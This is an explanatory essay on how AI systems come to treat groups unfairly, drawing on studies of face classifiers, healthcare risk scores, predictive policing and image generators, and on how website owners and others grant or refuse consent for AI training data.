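A system can work badly for a group of people because its training data contain too few examples of them. Poor coverage is a kind of poor quality, so "garbage in, garbage out" describes this well enough. The best-known case is face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for a balance of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. The table shows how many people each program mislabelled.

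| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

People often quote the contrast between 34.7 and 0.8 percent, but those figures come from two different companies. IBM's own gap was slightly wider.

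The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits, which might have explained the results. But South Africa's portraits were of similar quality and showed people with both lighter and darker skin, and Microsoft's program made mistakes only on the darker-skinned women among them.

An unbalanced test can hide this kind of failure. In IJB-A, a US government test set, 59 percent of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. At the error rates in the table, IBM's program would misclassify only about 5 percent of a group with that mix.

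None of the companies disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could only infer that it included few darker-skinned women. Later events support the inference. Prospect reports that face-analysis models do better on darker faces when developers give them better data, and that IBM built a new dataset partly from Bollywood films. It also repeats an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people in exchange for $5 gift cards, so a company can improve its coverage of darker faces while handling consent worse.

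More examples would not have helped in the next case, where the records were plentiful and correct.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

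The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic places, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

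Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. The bills accurately recorded the care patients received, but the hospital wanted to know what care they needed.

Suppose spending comes to $k$ dollars per condition, and a patient qualifies with a predicted cost of at least $c$. A patient with $h$ conditions then qualifies if

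$$k\,h \ge c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h \ge \frac{c}{k}.$$

Suppose patients qualify when their predicted costs reach $10,000. A white patient whose conditions cost $2,000 each would need five conditions to qualify, while a Black patient whose conditions cost $1,600 each would need seven. Predicting costs more accurately would only make the system apply this difference more precisely.

The study is best known for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatic places from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. This required knowing how ill people turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance. The figure is easily misread as the effect of changing what the software predicts, which the simulation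 did not test.

For a more realistic test, the team trained three new models that differed only in the label, the outcome each model learned to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
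| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend the original label. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758.

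Doctors had the final say over most places but did little to correct the racial disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if they had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, offers some support for using chronic conditions as the label instead of cost. It measured how much the data for Black and white patients differed. Among high-risk patients, it found a clear difference when cost was the label but no significant difference with chronic conditions. Racial differences remained among lower-risk patients.

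Leaving race out of the software did not prevent the problem. Other information can also stand in for race. American credit scores don't use race. But in Communications of the ACM's *AI Bias*, Yeshimabeit Milner, who runs the campaign group Data for Black Lives, points out that they have used zip codes, which still reflect the segregation policies of the 1930s.

### When predictions decide what gets recorded

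Police tend to record more crime in the places where crime prediction software sends them, and the new records then go into the software's next prediction. By contrast, a hospital's software doesn't normally change how many illnesses a patient has.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, showed how this could happen in Oakland, California. In 2010 the police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere in the city, although survey data suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. Lum and Isaac put the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime-prediction software, and used it to choose places to patrol for every day of 2011. The resulting patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, even though both groups used drugs at similar rates. When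 they assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 percent more crime, the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

PredPol told Mic that it excludes drug crimes from its predictions because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The experiment therefore shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, not how the company's customers used it. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether software or human analysts had picked the locations. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that software made policing worse, but it doesn't show that either method was fair, since human analysts often use the same records.

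*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a model simple enough to work out by hand. Two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime and start with one recorded crime each. Every morning an officer draws one record at random and patrols the district named on it. If the officer finds a crime there, it is added to the file, and no record is ever removed.

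Days without a crime add nothing to the file, so only new records change the odds. The first new record is equally likely to come from A or B. If it comes from A, the file holds two records for A and one for B, and the chance that the next record also comes from A rises to two thirds.

| Next two records | Chance with the file | Chance if the officer tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/4 |
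| One from each | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both from B | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/4 |

The same pattern continues for as long as the officer keeps patrolling. Every long-run split of the patrols is equally likely, so half of all cities that started this way would eventually send at least three quarters of their patrols to one district. Although every record in the file would be true, the software would never detect that the districts were the same.

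When a city starts with more records, its long-run split of patrols depends less on chance and more on those records. If the file starts with $n_A$ records for area A and $n_B$ for area B, A's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters $n_A$ and $n_B$, whose mean is $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$. Ensign and colleagues give figures of 609 and 379 for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Even if the two areas had equal crime from now on, the first would almost certainly keep between 58 and 65 percent of the patrols indefinitely.

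The theory predicts something more extreme when crime rates differ. If patrols find a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, B eventually gets all the police. That sounds alarming, but the word "eventually" covers a very long time. On average, the two piles of records grow according to

$$\frac{dn_B}{dn_A}=\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A},$$

so $n_B$ grows in proportion to $n_A^{1.1}$. Starting from 100 records each, B would have twice as many as A only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. For districts this similar, the persistence of old records is probably the more practical worry.

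Software that discards old records can start sending all the police to one area much sooner. In simulations based on the Oakland areas, Ensign and colleagues gave every record a 1 percent chance of expiring each day. Within about 1,000 days, the model was sending all the police to the area with more drug use, although only 57 percent of the drug use was there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it.

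The remedy is to discard some accurate records. If officers spend 90 percent of their time in A, the department should discard 90 percent of the records of crimes they find there and 10 percent of those from B. If A and B have equal crime, this leaves $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ of the possible records from A and $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ from B. In the simulations, the corrected data led to the right split. But this works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in A, the records will still be skewed after the correction.

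### Turning 90 percent into 100

A model's output can also be more lopsided than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that labels the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Men were 33 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures, but only 16 percent in the program's labels for new pictures. For "tuning", the share of men rose from 88 percent to 100 percent. Across all the activities, the imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points, though it grew in fewer than half of them.

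A model that learns frequencies can exaggerate them, partly because the software may always print the most likely word, as in the Canberra example. If 90 percent of the sentences in a dataset that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she" and 10 percent with "he", such software will write "she" every time.

A developer could easily choose that setting for the sake of accuracy. If the software prints "she" a share $s$ of the time, it matches the true continuation with probability

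$$0.9\,s+0.1\,(1-s)=0.1+0.8\,s.$$

Accuracy is highest when $s=1$, which means always printing "she". This is right 90 percent of the time, but it refers to every male nurse as "she". Printing each word as often as it occurs in the data is right only 82 percent of the time.

Chatbots usually sample their words, but often with a setting called temperature that makes likely words even more likely. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, so "she" appears 98.8 percent of the time.

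Post-training can have the same effect, or the opposite one. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of answer $x$, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probability is proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

If raters slightly prefer the more common version, enough to triple its odds, its share rises from 90 percent to 96.4 percent. If they prefer the less common version by the same amount, the more common version's share falls to 75 percent. The pretraining data are identical in both cases, so counting the pronouns in them isn't enough to predict what the finished chatbot will write.

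Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing the training data. They added a rule that the share of men predicted for each activity, across a whole batch of pictures, should stay within 5 percentage points of the share in the training set. This cut the average amplification by about 40 percent and lowered accuracy only from 24.1 to 24.0 percent. The low accuracy shows how weak the 2017 program was. When a program can't reliably identify who is cooking in a picture, its output is more likely to follow the usual pattern in its training data.

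### How much of it is real?

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, questioned how researchers measure amplification. They compared pictures of people in 62 occupations from the image generator Stable Diffusion with pictures from its training data, LAION. If $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated pictures for an occupation and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

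$$|G-50|-|T-50|.$$

Women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers and 10 percent of the generated ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. The average gap across occupations was 12.6 points.

But more than half of the training captions mentioned gender, while a typical test prompt, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but 30 percent of male ones. Among pictures of engineers whose captions left gender out, 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

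| Training pictures used for comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All those whose captions name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only those whose captions leave out gender | 8.7 |
| Only those whose captions most resemble the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |

When the team used the training captions as prompts, the amplification fell to 0.7 points. Most of the original figure therefore came from an unfair comparison, much as the mix of prompts inflated the "17-fold amplification" of unsafe images. The result also fits the idea that models learn frequencies within contexts, since "engineer" and "female engineer" are different contexts.

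This doesn't overturn the earlier study. Zhao and colleagues tested their program on pictures from the same collection as its training data, so a difference in captions can't explain what they found.

Somebody who types "engineer" will get men in nine of every ten pictures, whether or not researchers call that amplification. Small changes in wording also matter a lot. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

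### Choices that fall hardest on small groups

*Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (Hooker, 2021) argues that some technical decisions that seem to have nothing to do with race or gender cause or worsen bias. Two of its examples are how long developers train a model and whether they use differential privacy. The paper also argues that better data alone can't solve the problem, because real data are messy and nobody can anticipate every feature that might cause trouble.

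Differential privacy limits how much any single person's record can affect the result, usually by adding random noise. For example, a clinic might publish the average number of visits for two groups of patients, one with 10,000 people and one with 100. If it adds a random error of about 20 visits to each group's total to protect individuals, the large group's average changes by 0.002 visits and the small group's by 0.2. Training a model is more complicated, but a method designed to hide individuals will similarly blur patterns that only a few people share.

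Training length can matter because a model encounters common patterns far more often than rare ones. A developer who stops training when the average error levels off may do so while the model is still improving on a small group whose errors barely affect the average.

Compression can do similar damage. Developers often shrink a finished model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, then check that its overall accuracy has hardly changed. If overall accuracy drops by half a percentage point, and the whole loss falls on a group that makes up 2 percent of the test, that group's accuracy falls by $0.5/0.02=25$ percentage points. The average would still look fine, as it did for the face programs. Reporting results for each group separately would reveal the problem, provided the test includes enough people from each.

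### Is bias a data problem?

People argued publicly about these questions in June 2020, after PULSE, a Duke University system that sharpens blurry photographs, turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, explained the result on Twitter, as quoted in The Gradient: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the training pictures showed mainly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

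Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected to treating bias as a matter of data alone. According to VentureBeat, she referred LeCun to her tutorial on the subject. *Image Resolution in Black and White* summarises her argument that a focus on data plays down systemic bias among the people who build AI. The exchange grew heated, and Synced (2020) reports that LeCun announced he was leaving Twitter.

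The evidence on PULSE supports both of them to some extent. Its creators also blamed unbalanced data, and when they trained the system on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race was between 79 and 90 percent. But PULSE works by searching through the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate. The artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model and the same picture of Obama, started the search from different random points, and got more faces that weren't white. He blamed the search method, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. StyleGAN could already generate such faces, so the data can't be the whole explanation, although more varied guesses aren't necessarily more accurate.

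People often fix a bad design by changing the data, which gives LeCun's side a good reply to the other cases too. Obermeyer and colleagues kept the manufacturer's training method and changed only the labels, which they describe as part of the data that developers feed to an algorithm. Ensign and colleagues corrected PredPol's algorithm in simulations by discarding records, without altering the software. Someone repairing a system may therefore reasonably start with the data.

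But that doesn't make the data the cause. A hospital could have checked every bill, found no mistakes and still given too few places to Black patients, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The amplification in image labelling is also evidence against blaming the data, since Zhao and colleagues reduced it by changing only how the program chose its answers.

Some of the disagreement is about what "data" includes. If it includes the choice of label and the decision about where to send the police, nearly every case here is a data problem, but checking the records for errors would miss most of them. If it means only the records, LeCun is still right that biased data produce biased systems, but it doesn't follow that accurate data produce fair ones.

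## How do people give or refuse permission, and what do they want?

A patient may object to a company training a model on their hospital records, even if the records are accurate and the hospital's software treats every group fairly. Asking permission is difficult because several people may have a claim to the same record.

### Whose permission?

Suppose a newspaper prints an article about a village clinic with a photograph of a nurse, and a reader adds a comment about her own illness. The newspaper probably owns the article, though a reporter wrote it. The photographer may have kept the rights to the picture, but the nurse appears in it. The reader accepted the website's terms when she commented. A company that buys a licence from the newspaper has the newspaper's permission, but perhaps not that of the reporter, the photographer, the nurse or the reader.

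These people may also want different things. Artists and writers ask for compensation, control and credit, according to Longpre and colleagues. A licensing deal can bring a publisher money without giving its writers any of the three. The nurse may only want to stay out of the dataset. Platform users have often given formal consent without knowing it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, point out that the clauses about AI can be deep inside long terms and conditions.

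Some claims over data belong to a group. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and has refused to give them to outside companies, because it regards itself as the recordings' guardian on behalf of the speakers and their descendants. This is an example of Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance summed it up in 2019 as the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

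Under these principles, a developer needs the community's permission as well as the speaker's, since a company with enough recordings could use them to build language products and sell those back to the community. But a community's members can disagree, and somebody has to decide who speaks for them. A developer who downloads recordings from a video site usually doesn't know there is anyone to ask.

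### The people who label the data

Data workers rate chatbot replies, draw boxes around objects and mark abusive text. They know they are working on data, so their complaints are mostly about pay and conditions. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for an OpenAI filter. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 also covered its other costs. Some workers described lasting psychological harm.

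The filters described earlier spare users from abusive text, but they depend on workers reading it first. Those workers' consent means little if they didn't know what the texts contained when they took the job, and they aren't very free to refuse if they need the money for rent.

### Does publishing something give permission?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why information can be publicly available without being available for any use. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a new use violates their privacy if it breaks those norms. Nissenbaum compares uses by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The student who gave a newspaper a photograph from a queer event expected its readers to see it beside her interview. In a training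 dataset, the photograph and its subject are the same, but the recipients and terms are different.

The theory helps less when people disagree about the norms. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in 2024 that the understanding since the 1990s had been that anyone could copy content on the open web, and he called that content "freeware". He treated copying from sites that had expressly refused it as a grey area.

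There are decent arguments for his view. People learn from public pages without asking, nobody needs an author's consent to criticise a book, and search engines have copied pages for decades. Finding and contacting every rights-holder would be slow and expensive, so a strict consent rule might leave training to the companies that can afford it, or to those in countries with looser laws.

But search engines sent visitors to the pages they copied. That exchange seems to be weakening. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new permission system, cites a Pew study of 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15 percent when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear for different kinds of questions.

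In medical ethics, consent counts only if people know what they are agreeing to, can refuse without penalty, and can usually change their minds later. By that standard, someone who posted a recipe in 2009 can't have consented to its use in training a language model. An opt-out system doesn't meet the standard either, because people who don't opt out may never have heard that they could. Whether the standard should apply depends on whether training is more like reading a page or republishing it, which can't be determined from a theory of consent.

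### How a website owner refuses

Website owners usually refuse permission with a robots.txt file, which a crawler should fetch before anything else on the site.

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and the second is a request to stay away from every address that begins with a slash, which means the whole site. The next two lines make the same request of CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The asterisk covers all crawlers not named in the file. They may fetch anything outside the drafts folder, but the Content-Signal line is a request to use it for search and not for training. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, introduced that line in 2025.

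Apart from that newer line, robots.txt controls which crawlers may visit a site, not how the content is used afterwards. The owner therefore has to know every crawler's name and keep up as companies add more. The file also applies only to the site it is on, so a photographer can't use it to protect copies of her pictures on other people's sites.

Terms of service can be more precise. They can allow academic research and forbid commercial training, for instance, but most crawlers can't interpret them. Registries start from the work instead of the website. The start-up Spawning, for example, let artists search LAION's datasets for their pictures and record an objection. This helps only if developers check the registry and can recognise a copy that someone has cropped or moved to another address. (The legal force of all these signals is a separate matter.)

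### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known count. It covers 14,000 web domains behind three text datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and uses the Internet Archive's old copies of each site to track its rules from January 2016 to April 2024. The sample includes the domains that supplied the most text and 10,000 chosen at random.

Sites that completely blocked at least one of the AI-related organisations in the study supplied about 1 percent of the text in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and it reached nearly 45 percent for news sites in that group. The sharp rise came just after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could use to refuse AI training.

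A site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted even if it let everyone else in. The share of C4's largest sources that refused each crawler shows how much this matters:

| Organisation or crawler | Share of text from sites that block it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google's AI training | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
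| Google Search | 1.0% |

Publishers probably blocked the names they knew, since it seems unlikely that so many objected to OpenAI but were happy to help Meta. The audit also found that 4.5 percent of sites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says aren't its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

Terms of service restricted about 45 percent of the text in C4, much more than robots.txt did, although that estimate has a wide margin of error. The two often conflicted. Some sites forbade crawling in their terms but had no robots.txt file, so a crawler that checked only for that file would have found no restriction.

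### Who made the choice?

A refusal in robots.txt may come from a software company's template rather than a decision by the site's owner. In October 2026, Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compared the files of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites with the templates that software companies supply. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic.

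The Czech figure comes mostly from one company. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its shops' files between August and September 2026. Without that line, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84 percent. On platforms that add the refusal by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners have to switch it on.

Lawenda calls this *delegated consent*. The shopkeepers may be glad of the protection, but their files don't show that they are, and an empty file elsewhere doesn't show that the site's owner is happy for companies to train on it. With differences this large, whoever sets the default largely decides whether a site's file refuses training.

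The counts also miss many refusals. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt and so rarely records a site that blocks it. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Among those that responded, 2.94 percent of the sites on Common Crawl's list opted out, compared with 4.78 percent of those missing from it. The true Slovak rate was about 4.3 percent, so the rate based on Common Crawl's list was nearly a third too low.

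Blocks at the network level don't appear in robots.txt. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while fewer than 1 percent refuse search. In the five countries Lawenda studied, at most about 2 percent of the sites behind Cloudflare used its ready-made robots.txt. Cloudflare's customers may care more about bots than most site owners do, but a survey of robots.txt files alone understates how many sites refuse.

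### Do crawlers obey?

The evidence on whether AI bots obey robots.txt is mixed, partly because "AI bot" covers several kinds of program. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found only moderate compliance, with some violations coming from impostors using a known crawler's name.

TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licences to publishers, reports higher figures. According to Digiday, it found that 30 percent of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15 percent of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites in the first half of 2026 reached forbidden pages. Page fetchers are the subset of AI bots that load a page when a chatbot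 user asks about it.

These figures are weak evidence about training, since a page fetcher mainly collects material for one answer. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to such visits, because a person started the request, whereas Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every visit to a forbidden page as a violation, whatever the company's policy. Its business benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, though that doesn't make its counts wrong.

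A site owner can't easily check whether a company has trained on their pages. A server log shows that a crawler fetched a page but not how the company used it, and a company can get the same text from an archive without visiting the site.

### Blocking, payment and new standards

Cloudflare can enforce a refusal by turning a crawler away before it reaches the site. But if a company uses one crawler for both search and training, blocking it can remove the site from search results. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September, customers who blocked training would also block these dual-purpose crawlers, including Google's. They wanted companies to run a separate crawler for each purpose.

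Cloudflare dropped that plan. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced controls that let sites refuse AI training while staying in search results, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour these refusals. Microsoft plans to have Bing honour the robots.txt version from early 2027. Small sites no longer have to leave Google search to refuse training, but they again depend on the companies to do as they promise.

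An official standard has taken longer. In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, set up a group to standardise how publishers express preferences about AI. IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains why the group missed its September deadline. Several participants objected that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, so a site that refused "AI" might also refuse search. The group then proposed separate preferences for training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), for AI output, and for search results that only quote and link.

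The IETF's AI Preferences working group was still defining "training" and "search" at its April 2026 meetings, according to *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026). Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), a draft from later that month, carries a warning that it doesn't reflect consensus. A companion draft would specify how to attach a preference to a web page, but the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists it as expired. In October 2026, *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a guide from the website auditing company Lumar, still classed the scheme as a specification only.

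Other systems let sites charge for their content. Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, lets a site's robots.txt file point to a machine-readable licence with a price. Cloudflare began a marketplace in 2025 where crawler operators could pay for each page, and in July 2026 it moved towards paying publishers when an AI system uses their content in an answer. Payment for use in answers may suit a newspaper with fresh stories, but it does little for a novelist whose book was used to train a model that never cites it.

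### Who else gets shut out

AI companies have taken training text from both Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, another public collection of saved web pages. Site owners have responded by blocking these collections' crawlers. Among the largest sources in *Consent in Crisis*, 83 percent of the sites that blocked any of the organisations also blocked Common Crawl, and 32 percent blocked the Internet Archive. Other sites blocked every crawler instead of naming particular ones.

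This also affects historians, journalists and researchers who study the web. More than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl. The audit relied on the Internet Archive's old copies, so a similar study in 2030 may have fewer copies to use.

PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Lawenda cites a finding that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites. Experiments are needed to show how this difference affects the models.

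### What people say they want

Few people control a robots.txt file, so opt-out rates can't show what most people think. Loakman and Lin asked 212 members of the public and 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public respondents, 90 percent were against it and 4 percent in favour, compared with 64 percent against and 31 percent in favour among those who work on AI.

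The practitioners' answer is more surprising, since their work would get harder. Loakman and Lin suggest that the gap between the groups may reflect self-interest. Practitioners can gain pay and promotion from faster research, while many other people worry about losing their jobs.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. The team recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people swap surveys, and most respondents were European. People who feel strongly are more likely to answer. If 75 percent of the public objected, and objectors were three times as likely as everyone else to take part, the survey would report

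$$\frac{3\times 75}{3\times 75+25}=90\ \text{percent}.$$

With only 76 practitioners, even a perfectly random sample would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

A larger survey partly supports the gap. In 2024 the Pew Research Center questioned more than 5,000 American adults and over 1,000 experts who had published on AI, and the experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy. Those questions were about what AI will do, though, so the result can't confirm the 90 percent. Objections to training without consent also don't show what people would accept instead. Some might be content with an easy opt-out or a payment, and others might refuse on any terms.

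### A dataset built on consent

Sony AI, Sony's research arm, obtained informed consent from the people pictured in FHIBE before including them in the dataset, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Alice Xiang and colleagues describe it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, which *Nature* published in November 2025. The participants were paid and reported details such as their pronouns and ancestry themselves, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. They can withdraw at any time, and Sony will then remove their pictures.

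Those details make the dataset more useful as well as more respectful. The team found that some models did worse on people who use "she/her" pronouns, and traced part of the difference to those people's more varied hairstyles. A dataset of scraped pictures with guessed genders would have made this cause harder to find.

FHIBE is meant for testing models for bias, and its terms largely rule out training on it, perhaps because full consent is hard to get at the scale of training data. FHIBE has about five pictures per person. At that rate, a collection as large as LAION-5B would need the consent of 1.1 billion people. A test set can be small and still work well, so testing is a sensible place to insist on full consent. Withdrawing from a test set is also simpler, though it still relies on everyone who downloaded a picture deleting their copy.

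## Does a model trained only on permitted data behave differently?

Getting permission to use a text does not change the text itself. Suppose two developers train on the same recipe, one with the cook's permission and one without. The words are the same, so the recipe changes both models' parameters in the same way. If the developers do everything else the same way, they will end up with the same model.

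Permission can affect behaviour only by changing which texts a model is trained on, or how often they appear. If the people who refuse write much like the people who don't, leaving out their writing should make little difference. If most refusals come from medical publishers, the model should do worse on medical questions.

### Leaving out sites that refuse

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of respecting opt-outs. They took FineWeb-Edu, an educational web dataset, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. News, science and health sites lost the most pages, but the overall mix of topics hardly changed.

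The team then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the full dataset and one on the reduced dataset. They call the difference in performance between such models the *data compliance gap*. Across ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on the reduced dataset averaged 42.8 percent and the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 percent.

The compliant model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5 percent against 52.2, where guessing would give 50. Without WinoGrande, the non-compliant model leads 41.4 to 41.1. Neither lead is good evidence that one model is better, because the team trained each model only once and both scored close to guessing on several tests. The experiment rules out a large drop in performance at this model size, but a small one could easily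 have gone undetected.

The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of having less data. Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb-Edu, so there was enough text for each. A developer who already trains on all the available text would have 8 percent less if they used only permitted data.

On a more detailed test of factual knowledge, the compliant model was worse at facts that usually come from tables and lists, and easier to fool with statements written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims.

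To test the effect on particular subjects, the team continued training compliant models with pages added back from some of the sites that had refused. In the longer of two runs, adding medical sites such as WebMD raised the score on questions about medical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent, and on public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9 percent. In the shorter run, the first score fell by 0.4 points and the second rose by 0.6. Excluding these sites therefore plausibly reduces a model's medical knowledge, but only slightly. Adding news or science sites made no clear difference, though the medical sites had about ten times as much text as the news sites.

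### Why copies weaken an opt-out

Fan and colleagues also trained a model without data from any of 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. Its average score hardly changed, and it did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Much of what newspapers report also appears elsewhere.

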